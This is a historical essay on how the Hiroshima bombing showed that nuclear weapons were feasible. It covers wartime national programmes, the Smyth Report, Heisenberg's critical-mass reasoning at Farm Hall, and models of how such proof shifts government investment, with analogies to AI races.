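# Hiroshima as proof that the atomic bomb was feasible

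## What was in doubt before Hiroshima, and what did the news settle?

The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was the first nuclear weapon used in war and the first public evidence that such a weapon worked. Physicists had known since early 1939 that splitting uranium released a great deal of energy, and the governments of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had all paid for research into a bomb. But until the bombing, hardly anyone knew that one of them had succeeded, except people in the American project, their British and Canadian partners, and a few people in Moscow who read spies' reports.

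Hiroshima was a proof of feasibility, an event that shows observers that something is possible without showing them how to do it. A rival government that sees such a proof may step up its own work for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. It may be more confident that its money won't be wasted (the feasibility effect). It may want the technology more because someone else now has it (the stakes effect). Or it may have learned something about the method that makes its own work cheaper (design information). How much each of these mattered in Moscow, London and Paris after 1945 is a historical question, but it is relevant today because AI companies publicly demonstrate what their systems can do and their rivals draw conclusions. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord treated the bomb as a reference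 case for technologies of this kind, though he warned readers to take it as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map.

### How a fission bomb works

Uranium has two main forms, or isotopes, which differ only in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and about one atom in 140 is the lighter uranium-235. In December 1938 the Berlin radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon worked out that the nucleus had split in two and a little of its mass had turned into energy. Frisch named the process fission (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short history).

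A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two. If each of them splits another nucleus, the result is a chain reaction in which the number of fissions doubles with every generation. Eighty doublings take a single fission to about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. Many neutrons never cause a fission, however, because nuclei absorb some without splitting and others escape through the surface. A larger lump loses a smaller share through its surface because it has more volume for each square inch of surface, so a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus before it reaches the edge. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material in which a chain reaction sustains itself instead of dying away. In a larger amount the reaction grows, and in a bomb it has to grow fast enough to release its energy before the heat blows the material apart.

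Natural uranium will not explode, because the uranium-238 in it absorbs too many neutrons. One solution is enrichment, which means separating out the uranium-235. The two isotopes react identically in chemical processes, so the plant has to exploit a mass difference of about one per cent, over and over. The other solution is to make plutonium in a reactor, where a material such as graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a steady chain reaction. Some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also fissions readily. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium. But it tends to react too early and fizzle, so the Americans had to develop implosion, a much harder way of setting it off, before they could use it in a bomb.

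### Possible, affordable, usable

Before 1945, people who asked whether an atomic bomb was "feasible" could mean any of three things. The first was whether an explosion was physically possible. The second was whether a country could make the material at a bearable cost, and within years instead of decades. The third was whether the result would be a usable weapon, light enough for an aircraft, reliable, and worth more than the ordinary bombs that the same effort would produce. A physicist could be sure about the first and have no idea about the other two.

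Even physicists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need differed enormously. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a French physicist, published an estimate of uranium's critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons. No aircraft could have carried either. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, instead estimated how much would be needed if the uranium-235 were nearly pure and the neutrons fast. Their answer was about one pound, nearly a hundred thousand times less than Perrin's larger figure. They admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost, but thought it "certainly not prohibitive".

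Ord points out that the cost was the product of two poorly known numbers, the critical mass and the amount of plant needed to separate each pound of uranium-235, so errors in the two compounded. In 1939 Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of fission, thought that building a bomb would mean turning the United States "into one huge factory". By the summer of 1940 the Americans had not settled much more. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account known as the Smyth Report, lists the questions they then thought most urgent: whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances, whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, and whether industry could supply other materials in sufficient purity and quantity.

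Engineers could not settle these doubts with a small trial, as they normally would, because less than a critical mass of material does not explode, and producing a critical mass meant building most of the factory first. This expense prolonged the doubt. Many scientists on the American side at first hoped that some principle would turn out to make atomic bombs impossible. Smyth wrote in his *General Summary* (1945), the report's closing chapter, that this hope "faded gradually".

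The bomb's military usefulness stayed uncertain longest. A bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT might do less damage than 10,000 two-ton bombs, because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened. Smyth reported that the planners had good reason to expect such a loss. They also worried that a dud would give the enemy very valuable material. As late as the end of June 1945, Smyth expected one bomb to do about as much harm as a major air raid.

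The people in charge learned that an atomic bomb would work three weeks before everybody else did. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves, the general who ran the project, had expected the simpler uranium bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, to be ready about 1 August 1945, and he was confident enough in it to do without a full-scale test. But he reported that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring. The New Mexico test of 16 July 1945 used implosion, and Groves (1945), in *The Test*, told the Secretary of War that it had succeeded "beyond the most optimistic expectations".

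### Where each country stood by mid-1945

Britain produced the first official judgement that a bomb was practicable. In the spring of 1940 the government set up a committee of scientists under the code name MAUD. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had started with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make an effective bomb, that the device would fit in a modern bomber, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. It recommended the highest priority. The committee had given a firm yes to all three questions four years before the first nuclear test.

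The comparison with what happened shows where the paper answer was weak. The outcomes below are American ones, from Ord's figures.

| | MAUD forecast, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the uranium-235 plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | at least $870 million |
| Output | three bombs a month | one bomb every two months at the end of the war |
| Material for the first bomb | end of 1943 | summer of 1945 |
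| Power of one bomb, in tons of TNT | 1,800 (destructive effect) | about 13,000 (energy released) |

The committee underestimated the bomb and, by a wider margin, its price, but its report moved two governments to act. Winston Churchill, who said he was personally quite content with the existing explosives, passed the question to the chiefs of staff, who recommended immediate action with maximum priority. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, in Washington a few days after a disappointing report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Ord gives much of the credit to the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had not responded and discovered that the head of their uranium committee had filed the report away without showing it to his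 scientists.

A year later the British had a better idea of the cost. Attlee and Churchill (1945), in *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*, explained that by the summer of 1942 it was clear the plants would be vast, that Britain could not spare the resources from current munitions, and that German bombers were within easy range. The plants were therefore built in America, and British scientists went there to work on the project. By mid-1945 Britain could answer the questions about physics and use as well as anyone. On cost, it knew what the richest country in the world could manage, but not yet what Britain could manage alone.

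Germany had started early, with a secret project in the war office from April 1939, and by July 1940 its physicists had worked out that a reactor should produce a new element suitable for a bomb. A faulty measurement then persuaded them that graphite was useless in a reactor, and they spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. Their last reactor experiment, early in 1945, came close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Ord thinks the evidence suggests that they never considered a bomb working on fast neutrons, which would mean that they had only half answered even the first question. Gosling concludes that they were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning.

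The Soviet position is harder to describe because so much of what Moscow knew came from spies. Soviet physicists had worked out that a bomb needed fast neutrons, something the American programme missed for two years. But they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator for a reactor, and concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In 1943 they learned through espionage that this conclusion was wrong, that a reactor would make plutonium, and that plutonium would work in a bomb. By then the German invasion had made the work a low priority, and the programme revived that year had about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and a couple of tonnes of uranium. The Soviet scientists had a good grasp of the physics, but they had no evidence of their own that a country could build the plants in a reasonable time, and nowhere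 near the resources to try.

France had been among the leaders in 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris measured how many neutrons a fission releases, found enough for a chain reaction, and published the result in *Nature* over the objections of colleagues abroad who wanted it kept secret. The German occupation in June 1940 stopped the French work. Japan's project grew to about 100 researchers in 1941 and built several cyclotrons, machines for accelerating particles, but it was short of uranium and nearly everything else, and could not keep a high priority. The work in these four countries had not gone far enough for the usefulness of a finished bomb to be a practical problem.

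### What became public in August 1945

The explosion answered both the first and third questions. One bomb from one aircraft had left a city in ruins. Writing in 1962 in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth said "the great disclosure" was that "an atomic bomb could be made," and he thought everything else was secondary. The basic principles had been common knowledge among scientists by 1940, he wrote, but they did not know whether anyone could turn those principles into a bomb of practical military value.

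The explosion alone could not show what the bomb had cost, but President Harry Truman's announcement the same day did. Officials had been working on the text for weeks, according to Prologue Magazine, the journal of the US National Archives. In the announcement, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, Truman said the project had two great plants and many smaller ones, had employed 125,000 workers at the peak of construction, and still employed more than 65,000 to run the plants. He said the government had spent two billion dollars on "the greatest scientific gamble in history".

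Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, went much further in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* (Stimson, 1945). He refused to describe the methods of production or how the bomb worked, but he gave a surprisingly full outline of the project. Uranium was the essential ore. The all-out research effort dated from the end of 1941 and the decision to build large plants from December 1942, when, he admitted, numerous problems with the several possible production methods were still unsolved. Two plants were in Tennessee and a third was at Hanford in Washington State. He gave the acreage of the sites, the population of the towns and the names of the firms, including the chemical company du Pont, which had designed and built Hanford. While discussing peaceful uses, he also mentioned in passing that the production of "one of the elements" was already releasing a great deal of energy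 in regulated amounts. A physicist who had followed the subject up to 1940 could recognise that he was describing a reactor, and suspect that the element was a second bomb material.

The British statement, which Churchill had drafted and his successor Clement Attlee released, also described the earlier doubts. Churchill wrote that few scientists in 1939 would have ventured to predict a bomb by 1945, and that in the summer of 1941 a committee had found a "reasonable chance" of one. He called the American decision to spend so much "a heart-shaking risk", even with that research behind it. He mentioned heavy water as part of one possible process and revealed that the German effort had been far behind, which surprised people who had assumed that any serious country must be close to a bomb.

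The *Smyth Report* (1945) came out six days later. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, had been preparing it since March 1944 without knowing whether it would be published. It explained the chain reaction, the reactors, the production of plutonium and the methods of separating uranium isotopes, with chapters on gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. It described in general terms why the pieces of a bomb must come together quickly, and named the gun as the obvious way to do this. Groves wrote in the foreword that the report contained all the information the public could properly have, and he threatened anyone who disclosed or obtained more with prosecution under the Espionage Act. Setting that limit on what people could discuss was a large part of the reason for publishing an official account.

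Smyth left out the difficult part of the work. He did not mention implosion or reveal the nature of the barriers in the gaseous diffusion plant, which he later named as one of the major secrets. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* observes that he barely mentioned plutonium chemistry, although it was central to the wartime work. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book brilliantly misleading because it dwelt on the relatively simple physics and passed over the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy that had caused the trouble. "Misleading" is probably too strong, since Smyth's preface warned that secrecy had affected the book's emphasis as well as its details, but the criticism of its balance is right. A rival could learn from the book which engineering to attempt, but would still have to do the hard engineering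 itself.

In a working reactor, some fragments of split nuclei absorb neutrons so strongly that they can stop the chain reaction, an effect engineers call poisoning. The first edition of the report, of which the Army printed about a thousand copies in August 1945, included a sentence saying that unforeseen poisoning had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Someone cut the sentence before Princeton University Press published the book in September, but the first edition had already disclosed the problem.

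The Russian translation followed the Princeton edition, but when the American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed it in 1948, he found the missing sentence in its place, word for word. At least one technically competent reader had evidently gone through the report in great detail. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, says that the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence and that the discrepancy alerted them to the importance of the problem. The translation is good evidence of the close reading, but it is harder to establish whether the deletion taught the designers of Soviet reactors anything. The sentence did not identify the cause, xenon gas, and Smyth still listed the gas's strong absorption of neutrons in 1962 among the secrets that his report had kept. Still, an engineer who learns that a reactor's own products may stop its chain reaction can allow for the problem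 before it occurs.

### A price, a duration and a choice of routes

Ord calls the knowledge that atomic weapons were feasible "just a single bit of information", and a very important one. That fairly describes what the explosion revealed, but by the middle of August a government could learn more than that from its newspapers.

Truman said the atomic bomb project had cost two billion dollars. Stimson's figure was $1.95 billion to the end of June, which seems to count money that Congress had appropriated. Ord uses monthly spending records to arrive at $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945. More than half of that was spent in 1944, when the project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The total equaled nine days of American war spending, and the country had spent about three times as much on tanks. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, almost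 one American in a thousand, but so many workers quit that perhaps half a million people worked on the project in all. Atomic Archive compares the project's plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry.

Bohr had exaggerated the size of the factory that a bomb would require, so the news could encourage a planner who had feared something on that scale. But it was discouraging for anyone still working from the British estimates of 1941, because the actual cost was a hundred times that of the plant the MAUD Committee had imagined. In August 1945, the published cost replaced guesses ranging from a few million pounds to the impossible with a figure that a finance ministry could use.

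By Stimson's dates, the bombing came 32 months after the decision to build the large plants and about three years and eight months after the start of all-out research. A government could now see that a bomb could be built within the span of an ordinary industrial plan. It could also see what that speed had required. The Americans had run a crash programme with first call on money, people and materials, and had committed themselves to the factories before the research was done.

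The most useful part of the news may have been what it showed about the choice of routes. Before Hiroshima, a country that could afford only one kind of plant risked spending its money on the wrong one. The Americans had avoided that risk by building several kinds at once, which their successors did not have to do. Smyth wrote in his closing chapter that the processes the project had selected for serious effort "have worked", and that several of the others could probably be made to work too. The two billion dollars was therefore more than a follower needed to spend on any single method, though nobody outside the project could yet tell how much more. Later accounts show that the uranium-235 route had cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs, but Truman gave only the total.

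The news left part of the second question open, and the answer varied by country. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, and Stimson said that steps to secure supplies would continue. The United States had also built its plants out of reach of any bomber, with an intact industry and 6,000 to 10,000 scientists. A ruined country might reasonably doubt whether it could do the same as quickly. Smyth thought in 1962 that any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers was bound to build a bomb eventually, and that only the time was uncertain.

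Most of the guidance about routes to a bomb, however, came with the Smyth Report on 12 August. For the six days before that, a physicist outside the project had only the news of the explosion, a figure for the project's cost, some dates, a mention of uranium and whatever he could work out for himself.

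## How quickly could physicists explain the bomb once they knew it worked?

On 6 August 1945, ten German scientists learned about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held them from July 1945 to January 1946 and British intelligence secretly recorded them. Most had worked on the German uranium project, including Werner Heisenberg, its leading theorist, his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, and Paul Harteck, a physical chemist and one of its most effective members. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission with Strassmann, was there too. They learned from the radio that a bomb had worked, but not how. The episode is about as close to a natural experiment as the history of the bomb offers.

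The Farm Hall transcripts are incomplete. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), the listeners transcribed only what they thought important and then reused the disks, and most of the text survives only in English translation. But the listeners were mainly interested in what the Germans knew about building a bomb, so the transcripts cover that subject more fully than most others.

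### Disbelief, then guesses

The men already knew a good deal. In February 1942, Heisenberg had told senior officials in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force". He thought the same was very probably true of element 94, which the Americans called plutonium. He did not say how much of either a bomb would need.

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn felt personally responsible for the deaths, and needed a good deal of alcohol before he could go down and tell the others. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium. It hadn't, so he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities, or that chemists had found a way to speed up an ordinary explosion.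 Hahn, who had not expected a bomb for another twenty years, told Heisenberg that he was a second-rater, but eventually he too bet that the announcement was a bluff. The New York Review of Books published the conversation in 1992, with a commentary by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein.

The German physicists had reason to think they were ahead of the Americans. When Heisenberg asked about American work in May 1945, his interrogator, Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist and an old friend, replied that there had been more important things to do during the war, according to *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015), a preprint from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science.

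At dinner Heisenberg was willing to believe that the Americans had ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms of it would be enough for a bomb. Heisenberg said it wouldn't go off. This puzzled Hahn, because Heisenberg used to tell him that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and now seemed to be saying two tons. Heisenberg declined to commit himself. A little later he said the amount might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms, and that they did not know the order of magnitude.

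The official announcement at nine o'clock ended the disbelief. It evidently included the size of the American workforce, because the men immediately began to reason from it. Harteck thought the Americans might have used enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by weight. If one instrument cost a hundred dollars and produced a milligram of uranium-235 a day, a hundred thousand of them would be enough. He argued that a better method would not have needed so many people. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995) confirms that the Manhattan Project did produce its first highly enriched uranium with such instruments. Karl Wirtz, an expert on isotope separation, bet on diffusion, which the Americans had also used. Weizsäcker had already noticed at dinner that his Allied interrogators had shown little interest in anything except isotope separation, so he doubted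 that the bomb contained plutonium. He was right about the Hiroshima bomb, though the one dropped on Nagasaki three days later did contain plutonium.

### Why the first estimate came out in tonnes

Late that evening Heisenberg privately explained to Hahn how the bomb must work. He was right about the main principle, that the reaction has to run on fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 because slow ones would take too long. Hahn asked whether a bomb would need as much as 30 kilograms. Heisenberg thought it certainly would, but admitted he had "never worked it out" because he had never believed anyone could get the pure isotope.

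Then Heisenberg tried to work it out on the spot, starting from the 80 or so doublings that a large explosion takes. He estimated that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it splits a nucleus, and that the new neutrons then set off in random directions. A path of 80 random steps typically ends about nine steps from the start, because the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. He took nine steps of 6 centimetres, or 54 centimetres, as the radius of the lump and said that it would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy redid the arithmetic and got 13 tons, three more than any bomber of the war could carry.

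Heisenberg's slip in arithmetic mattered less than his mistake in reasoning. He had worked out how large the lump must be to contain a whole line of 80 neutron generations. But if each fission releases two neutrons, nearly half of them can escape and the number will still grow from one generation to the next. He needed to find the critical mass, at which gains and losses balance. Its radius depends on how far a neutron travels in one step, and hardly at all on how many steps the whole explosion takes, so it is much closer to one step than to the nine his reasoning gave. Because weight rises with the cube of the radius, a lump nine times too wide is about 700 times too heavy.

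In a lecture to his fellow internees on 14 August, Heisenberg did balance gains against losses, and he put the critical radius, the radius of a ball of exactly the critical mass, at 6.2 centimetres. By Meyer and Schwarz's account this assumed a thick surrounding layer that sends neutrons back. They compared the lecture with the notes from which Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had trained its staff, and found that the two took the same approach. Bernstein gives Heisenberg's figure for the mass as 16 kilograms and calls it reasonably close to the correct answer. (A solid uranium ball of that radius would actually weigh about 19, but next to 13 tons the discrepancy is trivial.)

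### Had he done the calculation before?

Heisenberg explained the bomb within eight days of learning that it worked. That is impressive if he worked out the theory from nothing, but less so if he was remembering it, and his earlier figures make it hard to tell which he did.

| Date | Amount needed for a bomb | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1942 | 10 to 100 kg | Anonymous report to German Army Ordnance |
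| June 1942 | "about the size of a pineapple" | Later recollections of his answer to Field Marshal Erhard Milch |
| During the war | 50 kg | Hahn's memory, at Farm Hall |
| 6 August 1945, dinner | two tons, then 50, 500 or 5,000 kg | Transcript |
| 6 August 1945, late evening | about a ton | Transcript |
| 14 August 1945 | 16 kg | Lecture |

Bernstein believes Heisenberg's claim that he had never done the calculation. He thinks somebody else in the project must have made the Army's estimate, and that Heisenberg's apparent ignorance of it shows how badly the Germans organised their work. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) similarly attributes the scatter in Heisenberg's figures to a lack of interest in finding a precise one. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes a kinder conclusion from Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb. Bethe thought the two explanations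 at Farm Hall proved that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb, and that he could have found the critical mass if he had tried.

Meyer and Schwarz agree that he could have, and they show how. In a report for Army Ordnance in the winter of 1939–40, Heisenberg analysed a reactor as a ball of uranium with a source of neutrons at its centre. He calculated the ratio of the neutrons escaping from the ball each second to those supplied by the source. At the critical radius this ratio became infinite, which means that the reaction no longer needed the source. The same equation applies to a ball of pure uranium-235. Heisenberg wrote in the report that only nearly pure uranium-235 could explode, but he never applied the equation to it. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, also finds the bomb's critical radius in the 1939 formula, though he thinks that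 Heisenberg misinterpreted it.

This part of the preprint is convincing, and it undermines an argument by the historian Paul Lawrence Rose. Rose traced the mistake Heisenberg made in front of Hahn back to the 1939 report and believed that it had misled Heisenberg for the whole war. Meyer and Schwarz show that Rose misread the ratio.

Their explanation of what happened on 6 August is much weaker. They think Heisenberg had known since the war that a bomb needed only kilograms, and that he overstated the amount at dinner in case the British were listening, hoping to trade German knowledge for concessions. Later that night, they suggest, he gave Hahn a simplified picture because Hahn was a chemist. But a month earlier Heisenberg had laughed at the idea of hidden microphones, and on 14 August he presented the correct theory in the same house. He could also have simplified the explanation for Hahn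 without giving a wrong answer. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he understood more than he told Hahn.

The most likely explanation may be that Heisenberg had a rough figure in 1942, his own or a colleague's, but never did the calculation that would have made him sure of it, and by 1945 had forgotten it or stopped trusting it. His lecture of February 1942 gives this some support. In it he said that a mass of uranium-235 would explode if the loss of neutrons through its surface stayed small compared with the multiplication inside, which put into words very nearly the right condition. If this explanation is right, in August 1945 he was applying mathematics he had used in 1939 to an idea he had stated in 1942. No document settles the matter, and Bernstein told Meyer and Schwarz that the exchange with Hahn had always puzzled him.

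### A story for afterwards

The men also began to revise their own past within hours of the announcement. Weizsäcker suggested that evening that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn did not believe it, and Erich Bagge, who had worked on isotope separation, privately called the idea absurd. By the next day Weizsäcker was predicting that history would credit Germany with the peaceful reactor and the Allies with "this ghastly weapon of war". (Germany had never got a reactor to work.)

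Heisenberg's recollections also changed. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records him saying on 6 August that a Foreign Office contact had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction". On 7 August he said he had told a senior SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. These may have been two separate conversations, but he can hardly have been sincere in both.

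On 8 August the ten agreed on a memorandum saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only internee who had done no fission research, later called the group's account the *Lesart*, or "version". In a 1959 letter he remembered Weizsäcker leading the discussions that produced it, Heisenberg mostly silent, and nobody raising an ethical point of view. Bernstein and Cassidy think the story was self-serving. A gentler account in Physics Today describes men in shock who contradicted themselves so often that later writers could find a quotation to support almost any theory. On either account, what the men said about their motives after the nine o'clock news about Hiroshima is poor evidence of what they had believed during the war. Heisenberg's technical mistake is better evidence, because a man who wanted to claim that he could have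 built the bomb had nothing to gain by getting it wrong.

### What the eight days can show

Frisch and Peierls had done the calculation in 1940 without any proof that a bomb would work. *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* describes how Peierls developed a general theory of critical size within months of the discovery of fission, but apparently did not think of a pure uranium-235 bomb until Frisch asked him about one. Heisenberg needed the news of Hiroshima to prompt him, but unlike Frisch's question, the news also gave him a way to check his answer. An aircraft had carried the bomb, so a theory that made it weigh 13 tons had to be wrong.

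However, this case does not isolate the effect of knowing that the bomb worked. The men spent most of the morning of 7 August reading newspapers, and Heisenberg had had access to them for a week by the time of his lecture. He also had plenty of free time and an expert audience, and we cannot compare his progress with what he would have achieved in the same week without the news. The Smyth Report is unlikely to have helped, since it came out in Washington only two days before he spoke. The newspapers also sometimes misled the men. Weizsäcker read that the Allies could not control the energy and wrongly inferred that they had no reactor, though the Americans had been running reactors since December 1942. He concluded that German work would still be valuable, and Heisenberg thought there might be money in it.

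So the news turned an expert's attention to the right problem, and he solved it in about a week. That doesn't show how long the same men would have needed to build a bomb, since they had no plant and no uranium-235. Heisenberg told Hahn that Soviet physicists could make one too, because there was "not much to it if you know the fission" and the whole difficulty was separating isotopes. Bernstein objects that hundreds of the best scientists in the West, who certainly knew about fission, had needed three years. Soviet physicists took four years, though Wirtz and Weizsäcker had expected them to take at least ten.

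When the men discussed that night why Germany had no bomb, they hardly mentioned the critical mass. Harteck said that just finding a suitable uranium compound for separating the isotopes would have taken a hundred people, and he could not get them. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Bagge admired the Americans for daring to risk so much money. He said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, every physicist would have lost his head.

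## Why can knowing that something is possible change what a government spends?

Bagge was describing a bet, in which a government commits money to a bomb programme before it knows whether the programme will produce a bomb, and gets very little back if it doesn't. Whether the bet is worth making depends on how confident the government is that the project can succeed (p), what a bomb would be worth to it (V) and what the project would cost (C). A state that only weighs the expected gain against the cost will build if p times V is more than C.

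### The bet in numbers

Suppose a bomb would be worth 100 units of money to a state and trying to build one would cost 30. The state should build if it thinks the chance of success is better than 30 per cent. A state that puts the chance at 90 per cent will already be building, while one that puts it at 15 per cent will not, because it expects a return of only 15 on the 30 it would spend.

Then another country explodes a bomb. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that August 1945 proved beyond dispute that such a bomb could be built, so p rises to 1 for both states. The sceptic now expects to gain a bomb worth 100 at a cost of 30, so it starts to build, while the believer carries on as before. A third state has so little industry that a bomb would cost it 120, so it stays out even though it is now certain too. Britain was in roughly this position in 1942, when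 it was convinced a bomb was possible but was overstretched.

How much would each state have paid beforehand for a perfectly reliable answer? Without the answer, a state can build blind, which is worth pV − C on average, or stay out, which is worth nothing, and it picks the better of the two. With the answer, it builds only if the answer is yes. It expects a yes with probability p, and then gains V − C. The answer is therefore worth

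p(V − C) − max(0, pV − C)

as long as V is greater than C. (If it isn't, the state won't build on either answer and has no reason to pay for one.) For the sceptic this comes to 0.15 × 70, or 10.5. For the believer it is 0.9 × 70, or 63, minus the 60 it already expected, which leaves 3. A state exactly on the fence, at 30 per cent, would pay the most, 21.

The sceptic would pay up to 10.5 for the chance of learning that the bomb is possible, which would bring it a bomb it would otherwise have missed. The believer would pay up to 3 for the 10 per cent chance of learning that the bomb is impossible, which would save it 30. Hiroshima showed that the bomb was possible, so it changed the sceptic's best decision but not the believer's. A cautious believer might have been putting off its most expensive plants until it was sure, and the news would end that delay. But it would have waited only if waiting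 cost it less than 3, so a believer in any hurry would not have waited. If a believer in a hurry suddenly spends much more after the news, something other than its confidence must explain the increase.

### Bidding against an unknown price

Ord counts the bare fact that atomic weapons were feasible among the most important secrets of the war, because governments had been so unsure how much money and time a bomb would take. He compares their position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the losers get nothing. A government's bid is its budget, and if the budget is too small, the government loses all the money it spent.

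In the usual all-pay auction bidders compete with each other, but in Ord's version the government bids against nature, because the bomb's cost doesn't depend on who else is trying to build one. So p is the government's confidence that a particular sum will be enough, and a minister can be sure that a bomb is possible and still have little faith in a budget of 30. The two billion dollars in Truman's announcement therefore mattered as well as the explosion, because other governments learned from it the size of a bid that had won.

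Ord points to the expansion of the Soviet programme immediately after Hiroshima as an example of the effect. The timing is equally consistent with other explanations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) made a more general version of the argument in *Information Hazards*, which catalogues ways that true information can do harm. He calls a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon a data hazard, and the general idea of using fission to make a bomb an idea hazard, since a well-prepared developer may be able to fill in the details. He adds that "the mere demonstration" that something such as a nuclear bomb is possible sometimes makes it more likely that somebody will replicate it.

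Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which publicity draws people's attention to a possibility that was already in the open literature. An adversary has countless options to search through, and publicity shortens the search. This is a useful addition to the model because a head of government who had never thought about uranium had not assigned any value to p, even a low one. Bostrom says explicitly that he is not trying to establish how common or serious any of these hazards are, so his paper is a good guide to what to look for in 1945, but it is not evidence of how large the effect was.

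### A bigger prize or a lower price

The sceptic can also start building without any proof if a bomb becomes worth more than 200 to it, because a 15 per cent chance of success is then enough. This is the stakes effect, and the British and American programmes were an example of it. Ord says a key motive for both was the fear that Germany would be the only country with nuclear weapons. At the time, nobody had shown that such weapons would work.

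A rival's success can raise V because it makes staying out more dangerous. Suppose that living without a bomb next to a hostile state that has one does damage worth 30, and that having a bomb would cancel the damage. V rises from 100 to 130. The poor state that refused to pay 120 will now pay it if it is confident enough, although it ends up worse off than if nobody had built a bomb. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives an extreme case of this for a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest even though they expect to lose money. That result applies to races in which the winner takes nearly everything. The second country to get an atomic bomb still had something very valuable, so the paper is a better guide to the pressure on governments in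 1945 than to their rewards.

A rival's success can also lower V. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models a race for a prize that may be unattainable, such as the Netflix Prize for improving the company's algorithm by 10 per cent. When competitors hear that a rival has made progress, they learn that the goal is probably attainable but that they are less likely to get there first. The news keeps them going if they were about to give up because the goal looked impossible, but it can only discourage them if they already knew it was possible. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted the bomb only for a monopoly should have lost interest in August 1945. Governments that wanted to deter an attack had more reason to build one than before.

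The last possibility is that the cost falls. If design information brings C below 15, the sceptic will build without raising its original estimate of 15 per cent. A spy's report or a hired engineer could provide enough information, again without anyone having exploded a bomb.

Proof that a bomb works may itself lower the cost a little. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician with wartime experience of secret research, compared scientific discovery to codebreaking, where the most important thing to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish. He thought that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. Heisenberg's week at Farm Hall is an example of what he meant. But Wiener gave no evidence for the figure, and it applies only to the scientific work. By Ord's account, that work made up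 only 8 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while about two thirds of the money went on constructing the plants. Halving the cost of the science would bring a bill of 120 down to about 115. Knowing that a bomb works might save a good deal more time than money, especially for a country with few physicists.

### Learning from other people's experiments

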